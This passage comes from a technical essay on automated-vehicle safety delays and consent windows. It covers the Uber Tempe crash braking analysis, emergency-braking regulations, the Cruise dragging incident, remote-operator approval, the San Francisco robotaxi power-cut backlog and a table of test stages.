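| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
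| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had lost some speed before then because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions. It then either treated her as stationary or predicted that she would move the way objects in the new class usually do. For a bicycle in a traffic lane, it predicted travel along the lane. Two of her positions a second apart would have shown that she was crossing the road, however the software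 classified her.

The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed this way, because it trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### When the software was allowed to brake hard

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or a *jerk* of more than 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so at 5 m/s³ the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

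After the one-second wait, the software checked whether braking within these limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

These rules worked badly together. An emergency, by definition, needed more braking than the software allowed, and a second later it would need even more unless the hazard had moved away or the operator had acted. The wait therefore made it likely that the software would rule out hard braking. It braked promptly for a hazard that needed 6.9 m/s², but usually did not brake for a more urgent one that needed 7.1 m/s² until it was too late.

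### What the second cost

NTSB did not calculate how fast the car would have been going without the delay, but its recorded speeds allow a rough estimate. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds, starting at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s). Stopping in that distance would have taken about 8.5 m/s², which is above Uber's limit. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² at once, its speed at impact would have been

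√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s, or about 18 mph.

With the jerk limit, the deceleration after t seconds is 5t. The car's speed is then 19.3 − 2.5t² and the distance it has covered is 19.3t − (5/6)t³. It covers the 22 metres in about 1.2 seconds, before the brakes reach 7 m/s², and hits the woman at about 35 mph. (Starting from the gentle slowing already under way would reduce this to about 31 mph.)

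| Change to Uber's design | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph (recorded) |
| Full 7 m/s² after the one-second wait | 37 mph |
| No wait, braking builds at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| No wait, braking builds at 20 m/s³ | 24 mph |
| No wait, instant braking at 7 m/s² | 18 mph |
| Correct path predicted 2.5 s before impact, original braking limits | The car stops about 6 metres short |

Removing the wait alone would have done little, because the rule against braking to soften a crash would have applied at 1.2 seconds instead. The alert would have sounded a second earlier, which might have helped the operator a little. Removing both the wait and the rule would still have left the jerk limit, which accounts for most of the difference between 18 and 35 mph.

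As the last row of the table shows, the car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's own braking limits. If the system had recognised the hazard by then, there would have been no emergency and it would not have suppressed braking. The delay, the braking limits and the late recognition all contributed, and fixing the recognition would have helped most. But designers cannot count on perfect recognition, so the braking rules have to work when it is late.

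Slowing a car before it hits a pedestrian greatly reduces the pedestrian's risk of death. In a 2011 estimate for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity, the average risk was 10 per cent at an impact speed of 23 mph, 25 per cent at 32 mph and 50 per cent at 42 mph. Even a reduction from 39 to 32 mph would save many lives over enough crashes.

### The operator and the company

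The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

An attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the woman was then in view about 74 metres ahead. Police tests showed that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road. An operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time. This operator looked up about one second before impact.

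The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. A new tablet had made recording events easier, but the remaining operator now had to do that as well as watch the road. A second person could have noticed the pedestrian or told the operator to put the phone away.

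Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. Its few checks identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the Tempe operator before the crash.

These findings make the one-second wait harder to defend. Uber relied on the operator as its main protection in an emergency, even though it had evidence that some operators were using their phones. The wait was in effect an unannounced takeover window, far shorter than most takeover times in the simulator studies. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned movement could be reasonable in a system still under development, but found that ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous.

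Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. In letters sent that December, NTSB (2019) urged Arizona to require each developer to submit an application that includes a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators.

### The braking system Uber had switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brake controller had no rule for choosing between two simultaneous braking commands.

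Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's path and walking speed. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, or about 4 metres earlier. Most of its advantage would have come from braking hard straight away, which supports the estimate that the suppressed braking would have mattered.

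The simulation probably overstates the system's performance, since it assumed ideal sensors and nobody could check it against a real run from the night of the crash. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was designed to respond to pedestrians. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 of the same year either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

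### Uber's changes

When Uber resumed tests on public roads in December 2018, it had changed both the software and the way it supervised its operators:

- It removed action suppression, after first shortening the wait in stages, and let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash.
- It raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
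- Volvo's warning and braking stayed on. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies agreed which system would have priority in which circumstances.
- Two people rode in each car, and a camera sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. The new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it, which avoided the collision in the simulation. A company will usually do well when it simulates a crash it has already studied, so the result shows that Uber fixed the known faults, but it doesn't show how the software would handle a different pedestrian.

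Uber also reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms after it removed the wait. The result is encouraging but comes from tests on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. False alarms can be more frequent at 45 mph because the software has to judge objects from farther away.

### The case for waiting

Unnecessary hard braking can cause a crash too. Suppose a car at 72 km/h (20 m/s) brakes at 7 m/s² for a shadow, with another car 20 metres behind it. If the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a relative speed of about 38 km/h, fast enough that a motorcyclist could be killed.

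In 2024, two motorcyclists ran into the back of automated test vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 to correct the software.

Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. This fits the theory that the cars braked unexpectedly, but the NTSB did not report why those collisions happened, and drivers also run into the back of cars that have stopped normally at traffic lights.

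NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla vehicles on 2 July 2026 without ordering a recall, citing the low hazard the braking had been shown to cause (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This suggests most of the unexpected slowing was too mild or brief to cause a crash. It is weaker evidence about full emergency braking, which slows a car much faster.

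Whether a delay before braking is worthwhile depends mainly on how many alarms are false. Suppose that a car has one genuine emergency per 100,000 kilometres and one false alarm per 1,000, and that one unnecessary hard stop in 500 leads to a rear-end collision. Braking immediately would then cause one rear-end collision for every five genuine emergencies, which is probably worthwhile if the emergencies involve pedestrians. With a false alarm every 10 kilometres, it would cause 20 rear-end collisions per genuine emergency. A delay would then look better, but a car with that many false alarms should not be driving at 45 mph on a public road.

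How long a false stop lasts also matters more than its first moment. If the software in the earlier example releases the brakes after half a second because the shadow has gone, the leading car has lost only 13 km/h. The gap is still more than 15 metres when the following driver reacts a second later. The car can therefore do most of its checking while it brakes and release the brakes if the alarm was false.

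### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. For a collision with a vehicle ahead, the system must normally warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts. If the system cannot predict the collision that early, the warning may come as late as the start of braking. For a collision with a pedestrian, the warning must come no later than the start of braking. Once emergency braking starts, the system must command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s².

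UN Regulation No. 131 covers lorries and buses, which can be harder to stop and may carry standing passengers. Its 01 series of amendments required the heaviest vehicles to warn the driver by sound or vibration at least 1.4 seconds before emergency braking, and to add a second kind of warning at least 0.8 seconds before. It also barred emergency braking from starting more than three seconds before the predicted collision, which limits how early a false alarm can cause hard braking. Later amendments extended the regulation to collisions with pedestrians.

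Regulation 152's warning time differs from Uber's wait because the regulation makes an exception for late detection. A car that detects a hazard early warns the driver before braking, but one that detects it too late for that brakes and warns at the same time. Uber's software instead waited, without warning the driver, when the hazard was most urgent.

In the United States, the 2021 infrastructure law calls for systems that alert the driver and then brake if the driver does not. NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 in 2024 to put this into effect. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) contains later amendments, including clearer requirements for the warning's sound and visual signal. The car must brake automatically at any forward speed above 6.2 mph (10 km/h) when a collision with a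 pedestrian or a vehicle ahead is imminent (AftermarketNews, *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*). The upper speed limits for this automatic braking are 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

The standard also includes tests for false braking. The car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars at 80 km/h, and the system may not add more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of braking. This limit allows mild braking by mistake but not an emergency stop.

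Large manufacturers have to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031. The proposal is still open to comment, although NHTSA's announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency reported that 2025 models had difficulty avoiding collisions consistently at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false braking and its risks, so the size of that problem is evidently still uncertain.

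Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), called the delay unnecessary. The group finds it odd that the government is speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned a federal appeals court to review the standard itself. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how the lawsuit and a regulatory freeze left manufacturers unsure what they would have to build.

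Nearly all new cars already have automatic braking, so the dispute is mostly about how well it must perform. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurers' road-safety institute IIHS, reports that 20 manufacturers have met a voluntary commitment to fit automatic braking to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes).

### Checking without holding back the brakes

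A designer who worries about false alarms can warn the driver early, brake partially or confirm the hazard with another sensor. The Tempe figures allow a rough estimate of what each would achieve.

An early warning does the least harm when it is wrong, although drivers learn to ignore a chime that sounds too often. It is also the least effective response if the driver is distracted. If the operator had heard Volvo's warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked as hard as the road allowed 1.5 seconds later, the car would still have hit the woman at about 26 mph, allowing 0.3 seconds for the brakes to build up force. The warning should therefore run alongside automatic braking.

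Partial braking works well if it starts early. Braking at 3 m/s² during the one second of suppression, then at 7 m/s², would have reduced the impact speed only to about 32 mph. The software had detected something in the road well before the suppression began. If it had braked at 3 m/s² from the moment it classified the object as a bicycle in the next lane, 2.5 seconds before impact, and then at 7 m/s² once it recognised the emergency, the car could have stopped about 6 metres short. Even with the 5 m/s³ jerk limit, the car would have reached the pedestrian at about 6 mph, and she would probably have walked clear by then.

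Braking early also slows the car for many cyclists who are just riding along the next lane. Braking at 3 m/s² for one and a third seconds cuts the car's speed by up to 9 mph, which would irritate passengers and the drivers behind. The designer can limit this by braking early only when the object's movement is uncertain, for example when the software has reclassified the object several times in three seconds, as in Tempe.

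A second sensor can confirm an obstacle in much less than one second. A lidar that scans ten times a second supplies two new readings in 0.2 seconds. If Uber's car had waited that long and then braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit the woman at about 24 mph, compared with 18 mph if it had braked at once. The second sensor has to confirm only that something solid is in the way, which is easier than confirming what it is.

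However, requiring two sensors to agree makes the car miss more real hazards. If each sensor detects 95 per cent of pedestrians and their misses are independent, only about 90 per cent are detected by both. Heavy rain or low sun may affect both sensors at once, so the second should be of a different type.

The car can avoid most of this loss by braking partially when either sensor detects an obstacle in its path and fully when the other confirms it. If the first sensor still detects the obstacle after a few tenths of a second but the second has not confirmed it, the car should brake harder, because missing a real obstacle could kill someone.

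## Delays before moving off, and waiting for a remote operator

A delay before a parked car sets off only makes it arrive later, unlike a delay before emergency braking. Waiting before an optional manoeuvre is almost as harmless. If a car behind a lorry doing 80 km/h waits three seconds before pulling out to overtake at 100 km/h, it ends up about 17 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, which adds about 0.6 seconds to the journey.

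A fixed delay before moving off causes more disruption when the stationary vehicle is in someone's way. A queue at a traffic light releases roughly one car every two seconds, so a robotaxi that paused for five seconds at each green light would hold back two or three cars every time. The delay therefore belongs before the first movement after parking, a fault or work on the vehicle, not after every stop.

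### Five seconds of warning

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran races for driverless vehicles in the desert in 2004 and 2005 and in a mock town in 2007. Its rules required a vehicle to flash an amber light and make an intermittent sound for five seconds before moving. Officials could stop the vehicle remotely, so the delay also gave them time to prevent it from moving off.

In Formula Student's driverless class, a car in the "ready" state keeps its brakes applied and shows a steady yellow light. It must stay in that state for at least five seconds, and it starts driving only when a person sends a "go" signal from the remote stop's transmitter.

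A five-second delay is sensible for people on foot. After taking 1.5 seconds to react, someone walking at 1.2 m/s gets about 4 metres away and someone walking at 0.8 m/s gets nearly 3 metres away, and either distance is enough to clear the front of a car. Five seconds is too short for a mechanic lying underneath, or for someone who is facing away and cannot hear the alarm. Those people need a switch they can lock open while they work, or a colleague who must give consent before the car moves.

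### Three seconds of indicator

Under Regulation 171, a Level 2 car must normally indicate for at least three seconds before a lane change. UNECE counts the manoeuvre as starting when the front tyre crosses the lane marking, so the car may already be moving towards the line while the indicator flashes. The signal can be shorter if national traffic rules allow it and other road users still get enough notice.

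Those seconds also give the car time to watch the lane it wants to enter. The change must not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap must not fall below the distance the car itself travels in one second. The rule assumes that the driver behind starts braking 0.4 seconds after the tyre crosses the line, or 1.4 seconds if the car has not had the approaching vehicle in full view for at least a second beforehand. The gap the car needs is

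gap = ΔvA + Δv²/(2 × 3) + v × 1

where v is the car's speed, Δv is how much faster the other vehicle is going, and A is the 0.4 or 1.4 seconds. For a car at 100 km/h and another approaching at 130 km/h, this gives 43 or 51 metres. The faster car closes by 25 metres during three seconds of indicating, so a gap of 60 metres that was ample when the indicator came on is too small when the car reaches the line. The car has to check at the end of the delay as well as at the start.

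If its sensors detect no vehicle behind, the car must assume that one is just beyond their range, travelling at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. That assumed speed is too low for a German motorway without a speed limit. A vehicle approaching at 200 km/h would need a gap of about 168 metres, so the driver's mirror check still matters.

If a lane change needs the driver's confirmation and the driver does not give it, the car does not change lanes. If the car abandons a lane change, it must inform the driver with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Otherwise, a driver who had approved the change might assume it was still going ahead.

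### Manoeuvres that the car starts by itself

The 2024 text of Regulation 171 also mentioned *system-initiated manoeuvres*, which need no confirmation from the driver. The car had to give the driver enough notice to react, "where possible" at least three seconds, so the driver had a chance to veto the manoeuvre. But the paragraphs meant to hold the detailed requirements were still empty and marked "reserved".

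In November 2025, the UN forum voted 41 to 0 to remove the references. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), they risked being misinterpreted because the responsible task force had not yet proposed approving such manoeuvres. The removal seems to have affected only the original version of the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) lists a companion change to the first series of amendments for that month's session, but that change dealt with sharing incident reports. A further proposal in April 2026 would delete another leftover mention from the original text.

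By contrast, the second series of amendments covers system-initiated manoeuvres off motorways and when the car is not prompting the driver to keep hands on the wheel. The forum's committee adopted it in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Whether a car needs permission before it changes lanes therefore depends partly on which version of the regulation its manufacturer used for approval.

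Mütze (2024), writing for ETSC in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, argues that regulators should prohibit such lane changes at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe. He accepts a car steering itself to the hard shoulder when its driver collapses, but objects to lane changes offered for comfort, because a Level 3 system could offer the same lane change and also take over legal responsibility. He adds that a system that often failed might keep drivers watching, but that nobody would approve one.

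Carmakers can reply that drivers approve frequent requests out of habit, so asking them adds little if the car already monitors their eyes. Tesla has let American drivers switch off lane-change confirmation since 2019, but when the magazine Consumer Reports tried lane changes without confirmation that spring, the car cut in front of other vehicles without leaving enough room.

No one has published how often drivers cancel a lane change, or how often they should have, so the three seconds of notice rest on judgement. China's representative asked the UN working group whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the task force's chair replied that each new series adds uses and is not meant to correct safety deficiencies. This explains the frequent amendments but gives no evidence that the earlier versions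 were safe enough.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software classified the crash as a side impact, which triggered a programmed response to clear the lane. The car pulled towards the kerb and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

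A timed hold on movement would probably not have helped by itself. Unless something had used the time to look again, the software would still have had the wrong classification after five or thirty seconds and would have pulled over. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side from the impact to the final stop. A remote operator looking at that image might well have seen them, so a hold that ended only with a person's approval had a real chance of preventing the second injury.

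Such a hold does little harm in a city street, where a car that has just hit something will block the lane for a while anyway. On a motorway it leaves the car exposed to fast traffic, and on a level crossing it could be fatal. The operator therefore needs to be able to release the car quickly, and the hold should apply by default after any contact with a person or any unexplained impact. The brake controller could enforce the hold without relying on the driving computer. Some cars already have pressure sensors in the bumper that trigger the bonnet to rise when they detect a pedestrian's leg, and the same signal could lock the parking brake.

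The rules don't always require a human decision before a vehicle moves again. After an emergency stop, a Level 2 car may not resume its speed control without input from the driver, but a robotaxi has no driver. The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles, as adopted in 2022, bar a vehicle from resuming normal operation after an accident until its safe state has been confirmed, but the vehicle's own self-checks can be enough. Cruise's car could have passed a check of its brakes, steering and computers while a pedestrian was trapped underneath it.

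Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed their software to keep them stationary after a crash of this kind. It estimated that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The remedy still relied on software to recognise the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the new response was never tested in public service.

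### Approving a movement from a distance

Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2024), in *Trajectory Guidance*, describe a system from the Technical University of Munich in which neither the vehicle nor the operator can start a movement alone:

1. The vehicle meets something it cannot handle, stops and asks for help.
2. The operator studies the camera images and clicks a series of points on the screen. The software joins them into a smooth path and gives each part a speed.
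3. The vehicle checks that the path is feasible and safe, and rejects it if not.
4. The operator looks at the scene once more, then approves the path or starts again.
5. The vehicle follows the path while the operator watches and can stop it at any time.

The fourth step exists because the scene may have changed since the operator drew the path, but it cannot remove the problem entirely. If the image is 0.3 seconds old when it reaches the operator, the operator takes 4 seconds to decide and the approval takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, a cyclist riding at 20 km/h will have moved 25 metres since the image was captured. The vehicle therefore needs the same final check of its path as a car whose driver has confirmed a manoeuvre, and the approval should expire after a few seconds.

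The Munich vehicle stops if it receives nothing over its connection for 80 milliseconds. At 5 km/h it moves 11 centimetres in that time. The team used a private mobile network on a test track. On a public network, gaps of that length would probably stop the vehicle repeatedly. At this speed the designer can allow a longer gap, since the vehicle moves only 70 centimetres in half a second.

In a trial by Majstorovic and colleagues, one experienced operator guided a driverless taxi with passengers past a mock construction site 14 times, seven with a steering wheel and pedals and then seven by drawing paths. The drawn paths kept further from the obstacles, which the researchers attributed to the operator planning ahead with a poor view of the distance. Average speeds were about 4 km/h with both methods, although the operator could have gone up to 36 km/h. At that pace, a 60-metre detour occupies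 an operator for almost a minute, not counting the time spent drawing. The trial shows that drawing paths works, but it provides little evidence about which method is safer, because it had only one operator, who always used the steering wheel first.

There also has to be a rule for when the operator's instructions conflict with what the automated system would do. In Munich, the operator was fully responsible for safety once the vehicle moved. Under the 2022 European rules, the automated system keeps driving. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed, the vehicle takes 30 seconds to travel 50 metres. A person within 10 metres of a stopped vehicle may also drive it by remote control under the same speed limit, provided they keep it in sight.

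If a manufacturer's safety concept depends on a remote operator, the vehicle must have cameras covering its cabin and surroundings, and an audiovisual link through which passengers can call the operator. The operator must be able to open powered doors. The vehicle records the time of each request for help and each response to within one second, which is precise enough to show when requests were queuing but not to measure how old an image was. The rules' performance requirements don't limit how long the operator may take to answer or how many vehicles one operator may look after, although events in San Francisco showed that both matter.

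### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car could also ask a remote worker to confirm that it was making the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog. Cars waited for answers on already congested streets. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

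The city's account, in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), is harsher. Summarising a hearing on 2 March 2026, it reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes and that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the emergency department called Waymo's hotline for responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A California rule that took effect the following July limits the wait on such calls to 30 seconds.

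The figure of 1,500 is probably the number of stops rather than cars, since the Voice of San Francisco reported "almost 1,600 stoppages" and Waymo reportedly had only about 1,000 cars in the whole Bay Area at the time. KQED describes them as stops of two minutes or more. If most of them happened at dark signals, roughly one crossing in five involved a long wait, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's statement that its cars "may occasionally" ask for confirmation. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

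The mobile network may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out cellular service as well as traffic lights. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith offers several explanations that he labels as speculation: the cars may have lost contact with the remote staff, they may have rejected everything the staff proposed, or the company may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's statement supports a shortage of capacity as an explanation but does not rule out the others.

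Smith, a law professor, also questions whether a car that waits in a live lane until someone answers counts as Level 4, since a Level 4 car should be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a good objection, because Waymo's confirmation request was a consent window and its default was to stay put, which is safe beside a kerb but not in the middle of a junction.

### 500 requests and 20 operators

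If 500 cars ask for help at the same moment and 20 operators each take 15 seconds per request, the operators need 25 rounds to answer them all. The last car waits 375 seconds for its answer, and the average wait is 195 seconds.

| Change | Requests to answer | Last car's wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 375 s |
| Each request takes 60 s | 500 | 25 min |
| 40 operators | 500 | 195 s |
| 250 operators | 500 | 30 s |
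| Cars settle 80% of cases themselves | 100 | 75 s |
| One permission for the whole area, with 5% exceptions | 1, then 25 | 45 s |

A real power cut is worse than a single burst of requests because the cars keep meeting dead traffic signals. Suppose each of the 500 cars asks for help after four minutes of driving, on average. The operators can answer 80 requests a minute, so each car gets one answer every 375 seconds. It spends 240 of those seconds driving and 135 waiting, so more than a third of the fleet is stationary at any moment. If the cars asked half as often, the operators would receive only about 61 requests a minute, and the queue would almost disappear. Even a modest cut in requests can therefore shorten the queue disproportionately, as long as it brings demand below the operators' capacity.

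*More staff* is the simplest remedy, but it is the hardest to sustain because hundreds of extra operators would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Calling them in only when needed would take longer than the first jam takes to form. According to KQED, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars, while the example assumes one for every 25. Extra operators also cannot help a car that has lost its connection.

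The existing staff can get cars moving sooner by answering requests in a better order. Smith noticed in pictures of the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the 500 cars stand in 100 lines of five, and only the front car in each line has a real problem, answering the front cars first gets every line moving after 75 seconds. Answering in order of arrival could leave some lines standing for six minutes. Prioritizing the front cars requires the company's software to treat the cars as one traffic jam rather than 500 separate requests.

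A *local default* is a rule that the car applies when no operator answers. For example, after 20 seconds it could treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross if its own view is clear, and otherwise pull over. This works without a network. But the car asked because it was unsure, and crossing by default turns a consent window into a veto window with no operator to veto the move. Pulling over is safer but requires a suitable place, so the car should ask early. A car travelling at 30 km/h that notices an unlit traffic signal 100 metres ahead has 12 seconds before it reaches the junction, which is almost enough time for an answer when operators are free. If none comes, it can still stop at the kerb before the junction.

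With an *advance permission*, an operator makes one decision for many cars, such as allowing them to treat dark signals in a district as four-way stops until ten in the evening. Waymo did something similar when it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively. However, one wrong decision then affects the whole fleet. The four-way-stop rule also fails wherever a police officer is directing traffic, as officers did at junctions that night, according to Waymo. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because of problems with manually controlled junctions and closed motorway lanes. A permission should therefore lapse at any junction where the car detects a person directing traffic, and that car should go to the front of the queue for an operator.

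The best way to handle a power cut is to give cars advance permission to cross ordinary junctions, program them to pull over on their own if a remote operator doesn't answer, and have enough operators for the exceptions. Relying on operators alone would be the most expensive option and the least effective.

### More stoppages in 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. The police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The cars did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). The police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026)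 mentions passengers who waited for hours and videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind. China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles (S&P Global, *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*).

"System failure" is too vague to show whether these cars were waiting for a remote operator to answer. If they had all lost a central service, more operators would not have helped. Each car would have needed a way to leave the lane on its own, such as the second controller that a driverless car in mixed traffic needs anyway.

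San Francisco had another jam on 4 July, when crowds left a fireworks display. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). The mayor, who has little authority to regulate the cars himself, asked California to make companies prove they can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns before deploying them.

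ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some of the cars ran out of power and needed towing. If a stationary electric car's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, it uses 9 kilowatt-hours in three hours, enough to drive perhaps 40 kilometres. A car with a low battery should look for a parking place early, because waiting in the lane for permission could leave it unable to move when permission arrives.

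On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A remote operator is of limited use here because a camera image rarely shows how deep the water is. The car should avoid driving into the water by turning back or parking before it gets there, and the company should stop sending other cars down the same street.

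## Testing the mechanisms and judging the evidence

The calculations behind a cut-off or a decision window use assumed brake forces, failure rates and reaction times, and tests replace some of those assumptions with measurements. The cheapest tests should come first and the most dangerous last, because a wiring mistake that costs little to fix on a drawing could kill someone at 100 km/h.

| Test | Fault introduced | Measurement | Pass criterion | What it cannot show |
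|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis | On paper, each part and wire fails open, shorted or stuck | Whether the relays would still open | No single fault prevents a stop, and the circuit reveals each fault before the next trip | Mistakes in the wiring as built |
| Fault injection on the bench | Cut and shorted wires, a bridged relay contact, a frozen processor, low voltage | Time from the fault to the last command that gets through | Within the time budget, with no restart until a person resets the circuit | How a vehicle responds |
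| Real controllers with simulated driving | Frozen, late and wrong commands in bends and traffic | Time until the backup acts; the simulated path | The car stays in its lane and stops in time | Real tyres, brakes and road surfaces |
| Closed track | The same faults at several speeds and loads | Stopping distance and sideways drift | Every run stays within limits set beforehand | Rare failures |
| Trials with people who do not expect the event | An unannounced takeover request, or a hazard that the vehicle ignores | Whether the person prevents the collision, and how soon they act | The share who fail is below a set limit, allowing for the small sample | Behaviour after months without a problem |
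| Periodic tests in service | Loss of coil current while the vehicle is parked | Whether each relay opens, and how fast | Both open on time, or the vehicle refuses to drive itself | A full stop at speed |

Each stage also needs runs with no fault at all, over potholes and near radio transmitters, to count spurious trips.

### On paper and on the bench

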